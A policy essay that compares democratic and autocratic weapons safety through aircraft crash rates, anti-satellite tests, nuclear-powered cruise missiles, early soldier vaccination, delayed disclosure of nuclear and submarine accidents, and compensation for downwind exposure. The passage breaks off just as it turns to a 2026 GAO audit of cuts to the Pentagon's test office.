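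Outsiders can count some Russian crashes because they happen near towns and people film them. When a fighter hit a house in Irkutsk in October 2022, the Associated Press counted it as the 11th reported non-combat crash of a Russian warplane in the eight months since the invasion of Ukraine. If Russian warplanes flew 250,000 hours in that time, the rate would be 4.4 crashes per 100,000 hours. If they flew 500,000 hours, it would be 2.2, close to American rates. Both flight-hour totals are guesses, and the count may have missed crashes at remote bases, so the evidence can't establish whether flying is more dangerous in Russia's air force than in America's.

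China publishes no usable rate either. Its air force measures serious accidents per 10,000 flight hours, and the military press sometimes praises a unit for a low figure, but the totals are secret. Kenneth Allen, a former American air attaché in Beijing, found some older rates in Chinese official histories, which suggest that accidents became more frequent during the Cultural Revolution, when pilots flew very little. For recent years, analysts rely on videos, local news and tributes to dead pilots. Zhang Chao, a naval pilot, was killed while practising carrier landings in April 2016, and state media announced his death about three months later, presenting him as a hero. A crash may never become public if nobody witnessed it and state media have no pilot to honour. China's rate could therefore be either better or worse than the American one.

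### Avoiding accidents by avoiding practice

China's military newspapers have complained for years about commanders who keep their accident figures down by leaving out dangerous training, a practice the papers call "passive safety". Air force units celebrate anniversaries of flying without a serious accident, and a crash can end a commander's hopes of promotion, so he can protect himself by cancelling flights at night, in bad weather, at low altitude or far out to sea. *From Theory to Practice* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Lyle Morris and Eric Heginbotham based largely on Chinese military sources, describes how pilots long flew scripted exercises under close direction from controllers on the ground.

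Chinese officers wrote these complaints to push their own side to improve, so they may exaggerate. But it would be odd for senior leaders to keep condemning a rare habit. Commanders in democracies are also tempted to cut out hard training, because a crash can ruin their careers too. An American commander who did so would probably find it difficult to hide, because his unit has to deploy and fly the missions that training covers.

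An invented example shows how avoidance distorts the accident rate. Suppose air force A has 1 accident per 100,000 hours of easy flying and 6 per 100,000 hours of hard flying, and divides its time equally between them. Air force B is half as likely again to crash in either kind of flying, with rates of 1.5 and 9, but spends only a tenth of its time on the hard kind. Their overall rates are:

A: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5

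B: 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.25

B looks about a third safer, although its crews are worse at everything. It has also learned less about its aircraft, because a fault that appears only in a steep dive at night will stay hidden until B's pilots have to fly that way in a war. Few accidents can therefore mean little testing, and a rise in accidents can mean that an air force has begun to train seriously. This may have happened in Russia, where fighter pilots flew only a few dozen hours a year in the 1990s. After Russia increased their flying, it lost or badly damaged at least six aircraft in about six weeks in the summer of 2015.

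Chinese training has become more demanding. In 2011 the air force began an annual contest, the Golden Helmet, in which pilots fight unscripted mock battles. In 2014 the Central Military Commission ordered more realistic training and told commanders not to avoid risk merely to prevent accidents. Taiwan's defence ministry counted about 380 Chinese military flights into its air defence zone in 2020 and more than 3,000 in 2024, many of them over water. It is unclear whether commanders now report accidents more honestly, and Xi's purges give them a new reason to be cautious.

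### How much regime type explains

Accident rates vary widely among democracies and within single democracies over time. The American Starfighter rate was about twice the German and Italian rates. India's overall rate fell to less than a third of its earlier level in under two decades, and the US Air Force's fell by more than 95 percent over several decades. The Marine Corps rate rose from 0.41 to 3.51 in a single year, though this was an increase from one mishap to eight. Regime type explains none of this variation, much of which is due to new aircraft, inexperienced crews and too little flying.

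No one can calculate the difference between regime types, because no major autocracy publishes the figures. The Starfighter comparison shows no consistent gap, since Spain lost none of its fleet and Taiwan lost more than 40 percent, but it covers only two autocracies, and neither designed the aircraft. Russian or Chinese accident rates could be double the American rate, and outsiders could not prove it. A gap of that size would mean many deaths, but it would still be smaller than the reductions democracies have achieved in their own air forces by replacing old aircraft and training pilots better.

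## The same weapon tested by different governments

Few weapons besides the Starfighter allow such a direct comparison between governments. The closest modern equivalents are anti-satellite missiles, nuclear-powered cruise missiles, and the COVID-19 vaccines that armed forces gave their soldiers in 2020. In each case democracies and autocracies dealt with much the same hazard, but at different times and for different reasons, which could explain much of any difference in how carefully they acted.

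### Shooting down satellites

The United States, China, India and Russia have each destroyed at least one of their own satellites in a direct-ascent test, in which a missile climbs straight to its target. The main danger is to other people's spacecraft, because fragments in orbit travel at more than seven kilometres a second and even a small one can wreck a satellite. The figures below are approximate and include only pieces that radar can track, usually those at least 10 centimetres across.

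| Test | Altitude | Pieces tracked | How long they stayed up | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, September 1985 | 555 km | 285 | More than 18 years | White House told Congress weeks ahead |
| China, January 2007 | 865 km | 3,500 | Most still in orbit | None; Beijing confirmed it 12 days later |
| United States, February 2008 | 247 km | 174 | 20 months | Public announcement six days ahead |
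| India, March 2019 | 283 km | 130 | 3 years | Airspace closure, with no mention of a satellite |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | 1,800 | Most fell within 3 years | None about debris; Moscow confirmed it the next day |

Debris lasts longer at high altitude because there is less air to slow it down. For a fragment in a circular orbit:

height lost per orbit = 2π × *B* × *ρ* × *r*²

Here *ρ* is the density of the air, *r* is the distance from the centre of the Earth, and *B* is the fragment's drag coefficient times its area, divided by its mass. A flat piece 10 centimetres square that weighs 100 grams has a *B* of about 0.22 square metres per kilogram. In typical conditions it would lose about 4 kilometres of altitude per orbit at 250 km, 60 metres at 480 km and half a metre at 865 km. An orbit takes roughly an hour and a half, so a piece at 250 km would fall within a day or two. A piece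 at 865 km would sink less than 3 kilometres in its first year and stay up for decades.

Some debris lasts longer than this suggests, because the collision throws pieces into orbits that rise far above the point of impact. Indian officials expected their debris to be gone within 45 days, but NASA's head said 24 pieces had risen above the International Space Station, and the last took three years to fall. The American count for 2008 and the Indian count are also low partly because many pieces fell before anyone catalogued them.

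India took more care than China in choosing its target. It launched a satellite into a low orbit specially for the test, and officials said they had chosen the height to limit debris, although the missile could reach about 1,000 km. China could have done the same in 2007 but shot at an old weather satellite at 865 km. The American target in 2008 was a failed spy satellite that was about to fall to Earth anyway. Washington said it wanted to destroy a tank of toxic fuel, though many foreign observers suspected it was demonstrating a weapon.

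The American test of 1985 was much less careful. It destroyed a satellite that was still sending back data on the Sun, and the debris lasted longer than the debris from Russia's 2021 test has. Few people worried about space debris in 1985. By the time of China's test in 2007, its space agency belonged to the international committee that had written guidelines on debris, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for China, and weaker still for Russia. The Russian test forced the seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, to shelter in their capsules.

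Democratic politics could both restrain and encourage testing. In December 1985 Congress barred the Air Force from further tests against objects in space, as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. But Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, announced the 2019 test on television two weeks before a general election began. Opposition parties complained that he was using it to win votes.

### The moratorium of 2022

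In April 2022 the United States became the first country to pledge not to carry out destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite tests, and the Carnegie Endowment urged others to follow. Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea joined by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* later counted 34 countries besides the United States that had made the pledge.

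China, India and Russia have not joined the US-led moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to encourage countries not to run such tests. China and Russia voted against, and India was one of nine countries that abstained (SpaceNews, 2023). The world has only about 90 democracies, so dozens of autocracies must have voted for the resolution. Whether a government had such a missile seems to have affected its vote more than its regime type did.

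The moratorium still appears to hold. The United States has not publicly withdrawn its promise, and no government has announced destroying a satellite since Russia's test. The *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), from the Secure World Foundation, a space policy non-profit, found that the armed forces now at war were using only non-destructive means against satellites. The report counts 6,904 tracked pieces of debris from all four countries' tests, including older Soviet tests of another kind. Of these, 2,773 were still in orbit, mostly from China's 2007 test.

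The United States gives up little by promising not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. It had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and its missile defence tests provide similar practice. The promise is voluntary, so a president could drop it without asking Congress, and it doesn't cover weapons that attack from orbit. A state with less testing experience gives up more by joining, which may explain India's abstention better than a lack of concern about debris.

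### Reactors on cruise missiles

A nuclear-powered cruise missile heats the air that drives it with a reactor instead of burning fuel, so it could stay in flight for days. In the simplest design, air passes straight through the reactor and comes out radioactive. A sealed design would keep the exhaust clean, but Scientific American's *Here's How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works* notes that the heat exchanger it requires would add weight and another part that could break.

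The United States began work on a nuclear-powered missile, Project Pluto, in 1957. Engineers ran its reactor at full power for five minutes in Nevada in May 1964, producing 513 megawatts, according to Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026). The government cancelled the project on 1 July, before the engine had flown.

Safety was at most a secondary reason for the cancellation of Project Pluto. *Pluto... A New Strategic System or Just Another Test Program?* (Butz, 1964) reported that Congress's atomic energy committee had pressed the Pentagon for flight tests and threatened to end the project without them. The House Appropriations Committee then cut the money because there was "still no military system or requirement for this powerplant". By this time the United States had reliable ballistic missiles, which were faster and harder to shoot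 down. According to Chapman University's *Project Pluto*, planners also thought the weapon too provocative, partly because it might have had to fly low over allied countries. Engineers also struggled to find an acceptable place to fly an unshielded reactor. Butz, who admired the project, repeated a claim that the radioactive particles would be harmless because the missile would scatter them so widely.

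Vladimir Putin unveiled Russia's version, the Burevestnik, in March 2018. Hecla and Kemp (2026), in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, cite reports of more than a dozen failed launches before 2020. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at the Nyonoksa test range on the White Sea killed at least five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Russian officials said they had been testing an engine with an isotope power source, but the state weather service detected short-lived fission products in nearby Severodvinsk, which indicated a recent chain reaction. Hecla and Kemp conclude that a criticality accident happened while a team was recovering a missile with a reactor aboard.

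The American diplomat Thomas DiNanno told the United Nations that October that the missile had been lying on the seabed since a failed test in early 2018. If he was right, Russia had left a reactor in the sea near a city for more than a year, a worse failure of care than the launch itself. Secrecy made the accident more dangerous for doctors, who treated the injured without proper warning of contamination.

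Russia said in October 2023 that it had successfully flown its Burevestnik missile. The Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) noted that Western experts had long been sceptical. Russia's next claim was more convincing. On 21 October 2025 a missile took off from the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya and, according to Russia, flew 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours. Norwegian officials confirmed a test that lasted much longer than earlier ones. In August 2026 both of Russia's aircraft for tracking missile tests were at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya. In The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026), a Norwegian analyst said this might mean another flight was coming.

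Hecla and Kemp estimate that the reactor produces about 4.3 megawatts in cruise and makes at least 5 terabecquerels of radioactive gas per megawatt-hour. A 15-hour flight would create at least 320 terabecquerels (4.3 × 15 × 5), about 0.3 percent of the radioactivity that Mayak put into the Techa river. Nearly all of the flight's total would be argon-41, which loses half its radioactivity in under two hours. The calculation leaves out material that leaks from the fuel or wears off the engine, which could be more harmful. A crash near people is probably the greater danger, and the failed launches suggest that crashes have been common.

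### Why Russia flew its missile

The most obvious explanation for the difference is that the democracy had a legislature to question the weapon's purpose and the personalist autocracy did not. Jake Hecla, who led the MIT analysis, suspects that someone in Russia's nuclear industry may have persuaded Putin to pay for it. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, called the weapon "kind of useless". A committee like the one that stopped Pluto might have agreed, though Putin may also value a weapon that frightens people whether or not it is useful.

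The US Air Force carried a reactor in a bomber in 1955, and the Soviet Union did the same in 1961, but neither connected it to the engines. Both countries gave up nuclear aircraft at about the same time, as better ways of delivering nuclear weapons became available. The Soviet decision suggests that military need mattered more than regime type in the 1960s.

Military need may also explain the later decision, since Russia presents the Burevestnik as an answer to American missile defences, which hardly existed in 1964. Hecla and Kemp think Russia's other missiles can still get through, but a government that expects those defences to improve might disagree. The United States has never had much reason to fear that its missiles would be stopped, so we can't tell from its record what it would do in Russia's position. One missile on each side, half a century apart, isn't enough to separate these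 explanations. Even if need or date explains why Russia wanted the missile, neither excuses leaving a reactor on the seabed.

### Vaccinating soldiers before the results

In 2020 armed forces had to decide how much testing to require before issuing vaccines, much as they do with weapons. In a late-stage trial, tens of thousands of volunteers receive either the vaccine or a dummy injection. The trial shows whether the vaccine works and can reveal harms too rare to appear in small trials.

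| Country and vaccine | When soldiers got it | First late-stage results | Protection against symptomatic illness in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, CanSino | Approved for the armed forces on 25 June 2020 | February 2021 | 57.5% (final figure) |
| Russia, Sputnik V | A few thousand by late November 2020, when mass vaccination began | 11 November 2020, from 20 cases | 91.6% |
| United States, Pfizer-BioNTech | From 14 December 2020 | 9 November 2020 | 95% |

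China approved its COVID-19 vaccine for military use more than seven months before it had late-stage results, and before the late-stage trial had begun. Chinese military scientists had helped to develop the vaccine, which uses a modified cold virus called Ad5. Some researchers worried about Ad5 because an experimental HIV vaccine built on it had seemed to make some men more likely to catch HIV. The armed forces have not published how many soldiers received the vaccine, whether they could refuse it or what side effects they had.

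Russia licensed Sputnik V in August 2020 after testing it on 76 people, some of them soldiers. The developers had reported interim results from a late-stage trial by the time the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced plans to vaccinate more than 400,000 military personnel. The fuller results were good, but outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published data, and the developers would not share the underlying records.

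The United States waited for trial results and for emergency authorisation from its drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration. Vaccination was voluntary for service members until August 2021. Military doctors later reported 23 cases of heart inflammation in men after about 2.8 million doses. That harm was too rare for the trial to detect, but waiting meant that soldiers weren't the first large test group.

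None of the vaccines caused a known disaster among soldiers, though luck may have played a part. China's decision looks the least careful because the country had very few infections by June 2020, so its soldiers had little to gain from an early vaccine. The low infection rate also meant that China had to run its late-stage trials abroad, which slowed them. The vaccines differed, so this comparison controls for technology less well than the other two.

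American caution came more from the regulator than from elections. President Trump wanted a Covid-19 vaccine before the November 2020 election, but the FDA required about two months of safety data, which made that impossible. The armed forces had been less cautious in the Gulf War. In 1990 the FDA let the Pentagon skip informed consent, and about 250,000 troops took pyridostigmine as protection against nerve agents, a use for which it was not approved. In 1998 Congress allowed only the president to waive consent in this way.

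### Ten cases from four countries

These comparisons cover only five satellite tests, two missile projects and three vaccination decisions. They tend to support the view that democracies take more care. Russia and China created the two largest debris clouds, only Russia flew a nuclear-powered missile, and both countries gave vaccines to soldiers before the United States did. If regime type made no difference, the chance of all three results would be about one in 60 (1/10 × 1/2 × 1/3).

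That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All five autocratic cases come from Russia and China, so the cause could be something else the two countries share, such as trying to catch up with American power. People also chose to study these cases because something went wrong. The result also depends on the measure, since the American test of 1985 ranks second, ahead of Russia's, when the tests are ranked by how long their debris lasted.

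The cases give less support to the idea that voters were responsible for the care. A budget committee stopped Pluto and a regulator delayed the vaccine, while elections gave both Modi and Trump a reason to hurry. Most of the care seems to have come from independent bodies that could refuse money or approval, which are more common in democracies. Autocracies can still change course without such bodies. China has tested anti-satellite missiles several times since 2007, but it has not destroyed another satellite.

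## How long accidents stayed secret and what changed afterwards

Independent bodies can demand a correction only once they know that something has gone wrong. If they learn of an accident within weeks, the lesson may reach the next crew in time, but after thirty years the officials responsible have usually retired and the equipment has been scrapped. The table shows how long disclosure took for six events in the nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, for Chernobyl and for two submarines. It also gives the most important fact missing from each first admission, because governments often admitted an accident quickly but withheld its cause.

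| Event | First official admission | Disclosure lag | What was missing | When officials supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford's Green Run (a deliberate release), December 1949 | Documents released in February 1986 | 36 years | The purpose of the release | In stages after 1986 |
| Ronald Maddison's death at Porton Down, 6 May 1953 | Minister's answer in Parliament, 9 June 1953 | 34 days | A warning sign in an identical test | December 2004 |
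| Castle Bravo, 1 March 1954 | Press release, 11 March 1954 | 10 days | The size of the area with deadly fallout | February 1955 |
| Mayak explosion, 29 September 1957 | Soviet statements in 1989 | About 32 years | Detailed records | Gradually after 1989 |
| Windscale fire, 10 October 1957 | Public announcements that week | Days | The inquiry's full report | January 1988 |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 2 April 1979 | Boris Yeltsin's newspaper interview, 1992 | 13 years | An official account of how the spores escaped | Not yet |
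| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Soviet news agency, 28 April 1986 | 2 days | The flaw in the control rods | 1987 |
| Sinking of the *Kursk*, 12 August 2000 | Russian navy, 14 August 2000 | 2 days | That the submarine's own torpedo had exploded | July 2002 |
| Chinese submarine at Wuhan, reported for May or June 2024 | None | More than two years so far | Everything | Not yet |

### Accidents behind fences

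The longest completed lag before disclosure is American. According to ACHRE, the committee that President Clinton set up in 1994 to investigate American radiation experiments, reporters and local people found the Green Run, a secret release of radioactive material, in 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years that the Department of Energy had given activists. Congress's auditors then found 12 more secret releases. Further searches by government departments raised the number to several hundred, dating from 1944 to the 1960s. Nearly 250 took place in one New Mexico canyon, where scientists blew up devices containing radioactive lanthanum to study how a bomb compresses its core.

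Most of the accidents that became public quickly were ones outsiders could see. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout, and Norwegian seismic stations recorded the explosions that sank the *Kursk*. After Castle Bravo, an American corporal who had seen the evacuated islanders described them in a letter home, which a Cincinnati newspaper printed on 9 March. The Atomic Energy Commission issued its press release two days later. When the military command sent the text to its personnel, it warned them not to reveal anything more in letters or conversations (Test Services Unit (1954)). The Japanese fishing boat reached port with its sick crew on 14 March, after which the secret was "out", according to the National Security Archive.

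Both democratic and authoritarian governments could keep what happened at closed sites secret for decades. But the Soviet explosion at Mayak spread well over a hundred times as much radioactivity as the American Green Run, though of different kinds, and no hidden American accident of that size has come to light.

Windscale makes a fairer comparison with Mayak, because it was also a plutonium plant and its accident happened the same autumn. Britain published a White Paper on the fire on 8 November. The Soviet Union did not admit the Mayak explosion until 1989. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in a British magazine in 1976, and some Western nuclear experts ridiculed him. The CIA had known of the accident since 1959 and also kept quiet.

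Even Britain did not publish everything. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan promised Parliament "the fullest possible information" while presenting a less technical version of the inquiry's report (Hansard (1957)). He withheld the original because its account of British failings might have stopped the United States from resuming nuclear cooperation, according to IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. When the original became public in 1988, a minister said the released records contained nothing new about the fire's causes or effects (Hansard (1988)). If the minister was right, the secrecy protected the government's reputation in Washington and hid little that engineers needed.

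Maddison's death is the clearest case of a democracy promptly admitting an accident at a closed military site. Deaths in Britain must be explained to a coroner, and a member of Parliament asked about this one, so Parliament heard about it within 34 days. But the coroner held his inquest in secret, and the minister told Parliament that staff had taken the same precautions as in thousands of earlier trials (Hansard (1953)). Parliament did not hear about the negligence until 51 years after the death, when the Ministry of Defence apologised because scientists had gone ahead although an identical test two days earlier had produced a bad blood result in another man (Hansard (2004)).

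A government can also disclose an accident quickly but misleadingly. In a press release of 11 March 1954, the United States described Bravo as part of "routine atomic tests" and said that the people exposed were well. At the end of the month Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, reported that the islanders seemed "well and happy" (Strauss, *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*, 1954), although many people from Rongelap already had burns and were losing their hair. He also placed the Japanese boat well inside the danger area, but it had been 14 miles outside. The Commission did not reveal until the following February that fallout had made about 7,000 square miles so dangerous that people there might have needed evacuation or shelter to survive (Atomic Energy Commission, *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, 1955).

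Macmillan, too, told Parliament there was no evidence that the Windscale fire had significantly harmed anybody. The later collective dose estimate of 2,000 person-sieverts implies about 100 fatal cancers at the usual rate of 5 percent per sievert, though nobody could tell which cancers the fire had caused.

### The *Kursk* and the submarine at Wuhan

Russia had competitive elections and independent television when the *Kursk* sank. The navy waited two days to announce the loss, gave the wrong date and said that rescuers were in contact with the crew. Senior officers blamed a collision with a foreign submarine. Russia accepted British and Norwegian help on 16 August. Five days later, Norwegian divers opened the rear hatch and found the compartment flooded. The men who survived the explosions probably died within hours, too soon for a faster admission to have saved them.

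Russian prosecutors concluded in 2002 that hydrogen peroxide had leaked from a practice torpedo aboard the *Kursk* and exploded. Britain had already given up peroxide torpedoes after one exploded aboard the submarine *Sidon* in 1955 and killed 13 men. Russia withdrew that type of torpedo after the *Kursk* sank, and it also seems to have learned to seek foreign help sooner. When a small Russian submarine became tangled on the Pacific seabed in August 2005, Moscow quickly asked for help, and a British underwater robot freed all seven men.

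Russia's openness did not last. Television stations had harshly criticised President Putin over the *Kursk*, and in 2001 a state-controlled company took over NTV, the main independent channel. In July 2019 a fire killed 14 officers on a secret nuclear submarine. The defence ministry announced the deaths the next day, but the Kremlin called the details a state secret. The announcement came sooner than it had for the *Kursk*, but the public learned much less.

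In April 2003 all 70 men aboard a Chinese diesel submarine died, and state media announced it about two weeks later. The party then dismissed the navy's commander and its political commissar. The government has made no comparable announcement about a sinking reported in 2024. In September of that year The Wall Street Journal reported that the first submarine of a new class had sunk beside a pier in Wuhan in late spring. Thomas Shugart, a former American submarine officer, had noticed floating cranes gathering there in commercial satellite images. American officials said the submarine was nuclear-powered, but some analysts doubted this because the shipyard had built only conventional submarines.

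Chinese officials said they had no information. The images can't show why the submarine sank, whether it had nuclear fuel on board or whether anyone died. China's navy may have investigated thoroughly and corrected the fault, as the Soviet Union did with its early-warning system after 1983, but nobody has told the people of Wuhan, a city of more than ten million, what happened at the pier.

### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

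Secrecy does the most damage when it keeps a known fault from a machine's operators. Chernobyl's reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going. Steam absorbed fewer, so in some conditions boiling raised the reactor's power, which produced more steam.

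The control rods had a second fault. Each had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. If he then pressed the emergency button, the descending graphite pushed out that water before the absorbing section had gone in far enough to help. An emergency shutdown could therefore raise the power in the bottom of the reactor for the first few seconds. The rods took 18 seconds to go in completely.

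Soviet engineers had two warnings before Chernobyl. In 1975 an RBMK at Leningrad had an accident that damaged its fuel. In 1983 staff starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania discovered the effect of the graphite. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that Chernobyl's staff did not know the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident. After Ignalina, the chief designer did write to the other plants, promising design changes and limits on how far operators could withdraw the control rods, but he never made the changes and the plants never adopted the limits. Engineers apparently thought the dangerous conditions would not arise.

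One rule did reach Chernobyl from the Leningrad accident. Operators had to shut down the reactor if it had less than the equivalent of 15 control rods in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test that destroyed the reactor, wrote in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that plant staff understood this as a rule for keeping power evenly spread. Nobody had explained that breaking it could make the reactor unstable and the emergency button dangerous. The instrument that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to give a reading. On the night of the Chernobyl accident, the operators went far below the limit and probably did not know the margin at the critical moment.

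Soviet secrecy explains only part of this. Engineers received the Ignalina warning but failed to act on it. Something similar happened in the United States. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to warn its other customers. The company had still not done so 18 months later, when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake. Public openness did not prevent that accident, although American utilities then set up an institute to share such reports. Soviet officials could read about Three Mile Island as easily as anyone, but the agency's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons.

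Secrecy did have a larger effect on who took the blame. In August 1986 Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking rules. They admitted weaknesses in the design, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* noted at the time, but did not mention the rods. The advisory group's first report, INSAG-1, largely accepted their account. So did many Western nuclear professionals, who also wanted to show that their own reactors were different (Nuclear Engineering International). In July 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, its former chief engineer and Dyatlov to ten years each. Three others received shorter sentences, and none of the six had designed the reactor.

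Western analysts had meanwhile found it hard to reproduce the reported power surge from steam alone, and suggested that the rods had contributed. Soviet experts confirmed this in 1987. A Soviet commission had re-examined the accident by 1991, and in 1992 the advisory group revised its view in INSAG-7, withdrawing several accusations against the operators. No rule had forbidden running the reactor at such low power, for example, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system. The group still thought that the operators had acted badly, above all by changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. But it shifted the emphasis to the design and to a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production, and it called the failure to remove a known fault "reprehensible".

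Soviet engineers were repairing the other RBMKs while the official account still blamed the operators. They added absorbers to the core, used richer fuel, made the control rods insert faster and put a display of the safety margin in the control room. An autocracy could therefore fix a fault before it had told the whole truth about it. But because the official account was false, people living near the remaining RBMKs could not judge whether the repairs were enough. Chernobyl's last reactor ran until December 2000.

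### Repairs, inquiries and compensation

Democracies and autocracies differ little in the technical repairs they make after accidents, although if democracies are better at correction than at prevention, the difference should be clearest once an accident becomes public. The Soviet Union rebuilt much of Mayak's equipment in secret and modified its reactors after Chernobyl. Publicity did speed up one American correction. Once the Japanese fishermen's illness became known, the US commander in the Pacific enlarged the danger zone around Bikini from 57,000 to 570,000 square miles, with more tests still to come that spring. Britain created an inspectorate for civil reactors in 1959, two years after the Windscale fire, but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which had run Windscale. When a member of Parliament proposed an independent committee for future accidents, Macmillan replied that nearly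 all the experts worked for the Authority.

Democracies have more ways to force old secrets out. An American newspaper's articles about patients whom doctors had injected with plutonium led to Clinton's inquiry in 1994. The panel concluded the next year that secrecy had probably done more damage than the radiation (American Institute of Physics, *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments*, 1995). In Britain, veterans' complaints led to a police investigation of Porton Down, and the attorney general ordered a new inquest into Maddison's death. After 64 days of evidence, the jury decided in November 2004 that the state had unlawfully killed him (University of Kent, *Ronald Maddison*). The ministry at first planned to challenge the verdict, then admitted gross negligence in 2006. In 2008 it paid £3 million to about 360 other veterans, roughly £8,300 each.

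The Soviet disclosures depended on political change. The government acknowledged Mayak under Gorbachev's reforms, and Yeltsin admitted the truth about the Sverdlovsk leak after the Soviet Union had collapsed, although he had been the local party chief when it happened (CBS News). An admission that depends on one leader's goodwill is easier to take back than a jury's verdict, and some Russian officials have since returned to blaming tainted meat, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak*.

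Compensation for nuclear tests came late everywhere.

| Country where people were exposed | First test | First compensation law for people downwind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1990; New Mexico added in 2025 | 45 years; 80 for New Mexico |
| Kazakhstan | 1949 | 1992 | 43 years |
| Algeria and French Polynesia | 1960 | 2010 (French law) | 50 years |
| China | 1964 | None published | 62 years so far |

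Under the version of the American law that Congress passed in July 2025, someone who lived long enough in a listed area and later developed a listed cancer can receive $100,000 without proving that radiation caused the illness (Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*). The previous version lapsed because Congress failed to renew it, and the journalist Shondiin Silversmith reported that the programme accepted no claims after 10 June 2024. Congress revived it as part of a large tax and spending bill, which passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 (Kimball 2025, *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*). New claims must arrive by the end of 2027.

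That law's provision for people downwind covers only tests inside the United States. Japan, whose friendship Washington needed, received $2 million in January 1955, ten months after Bravo, but the people of Rongelap received nothing until the mid-1960s. A tribunal later awarded Marshall Islanders more than $2 billion but had money to pay only a small part.

France's 2010 law covers both of its testing regions and presumes that radiation caused certain cancers. At first, the state could reject a claim by showing that the risk had been negligible, and it rejected nearly all claims. Parliament removed that exception in 2017 and introduced a minimum dose of 1 millisievert the next year. Eligibility therefore depends partly on official dose estimates, which independent researchers dispute. Britain has no such law for people exposed to its tests, and in 2012 its Supreme Court ruled that most of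 the veterans suing the government had waited too long. Decades of secrecy about doses had made it harder for them to sue earlier.

Kazakhstan's experience counts against the idea that only democracies compensate victims. In 1989, after an underground test at Semipalatinsk leaked radioactive gas, a protest movement formed and helped end testing there. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who went on to rule for nearly three decades as a personalist autocrat, closed the site in August 1991. His government passed a compensation law in December 1992, sooner after the first test there than the United States or France did after theirs. The payments were small, and inflation soon reduced their value. Nazarbayev could also acknowledge the harm easily because Moscow had caused it. American and French legislators had to admit the faults of their own states, which still had the same constitutions and many of the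 same agencies as during the tests.

No autocracy in these cases has set up an independent inquiry into its own weapons programme while the same regime remained in power. China is the closest test of whether one would, since the Communist Party has ruled throughout. In 2008 a minister said that the state had begun paying subsidies to military personnel who took part in its nuclear tests, so it had accepted some responsibility. People downwind in Xinjiang and Gansu have no published compensation scheme, and without the measurements from Lop Nur they would struggle to show what dose they received.

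## Weapons and AI testing in the United States since 2025

An elected government can weaken the independent bodies that check its weapons. Since 2025 the Trump administration has shrunk the Pentagon test office and ordered the armed forces to adopt AI much faster, describing military AI as a race. Race models suggest that governments that see it this way may take more risks. The recent American record helps to show whether auditors, legislators and reporters can stop a government from taking such risks, or at least find out in time.

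### Cutting the test office

Congress sets the office's duties, so a defence secretary cannot cancel them. Its director approves the plans for operational tests of major weapons. He also oversees live-fire tests, which fire real munitions at a weapon to see whether it and its crew would survive. Before a major weapon goes into full production, he must tell the secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is fit for combat. He also sends Congress an annual report, and if he classifies it he must supply an unclassified version. But he can't stop production, so his influence depends on others acting on his findings.

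On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, only one of them a senior executive, and 15 military staff. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gave officials seven days to send redundancy notices and end the contracts for support staff. Hegseth put the office's senior leaders on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to run it.

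Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get good weapons to troops quickly, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. DefenseScoop reported that he also promised in a video that troops would get what they needed faster. The Pentagon later told Senator Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had taken part in the review. In August 2026, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross were still asking for the studies behind the order and the savings figure (Office of Senator Warren 2026).

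The order removed most of the people who carried out the office's legal duties but left the duties in place. Hegseth could do this because the law requires a sufficient staff but does not specify a number.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the results in an audit it published on 30 June 2026. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives these figures for authorised civilian posts.

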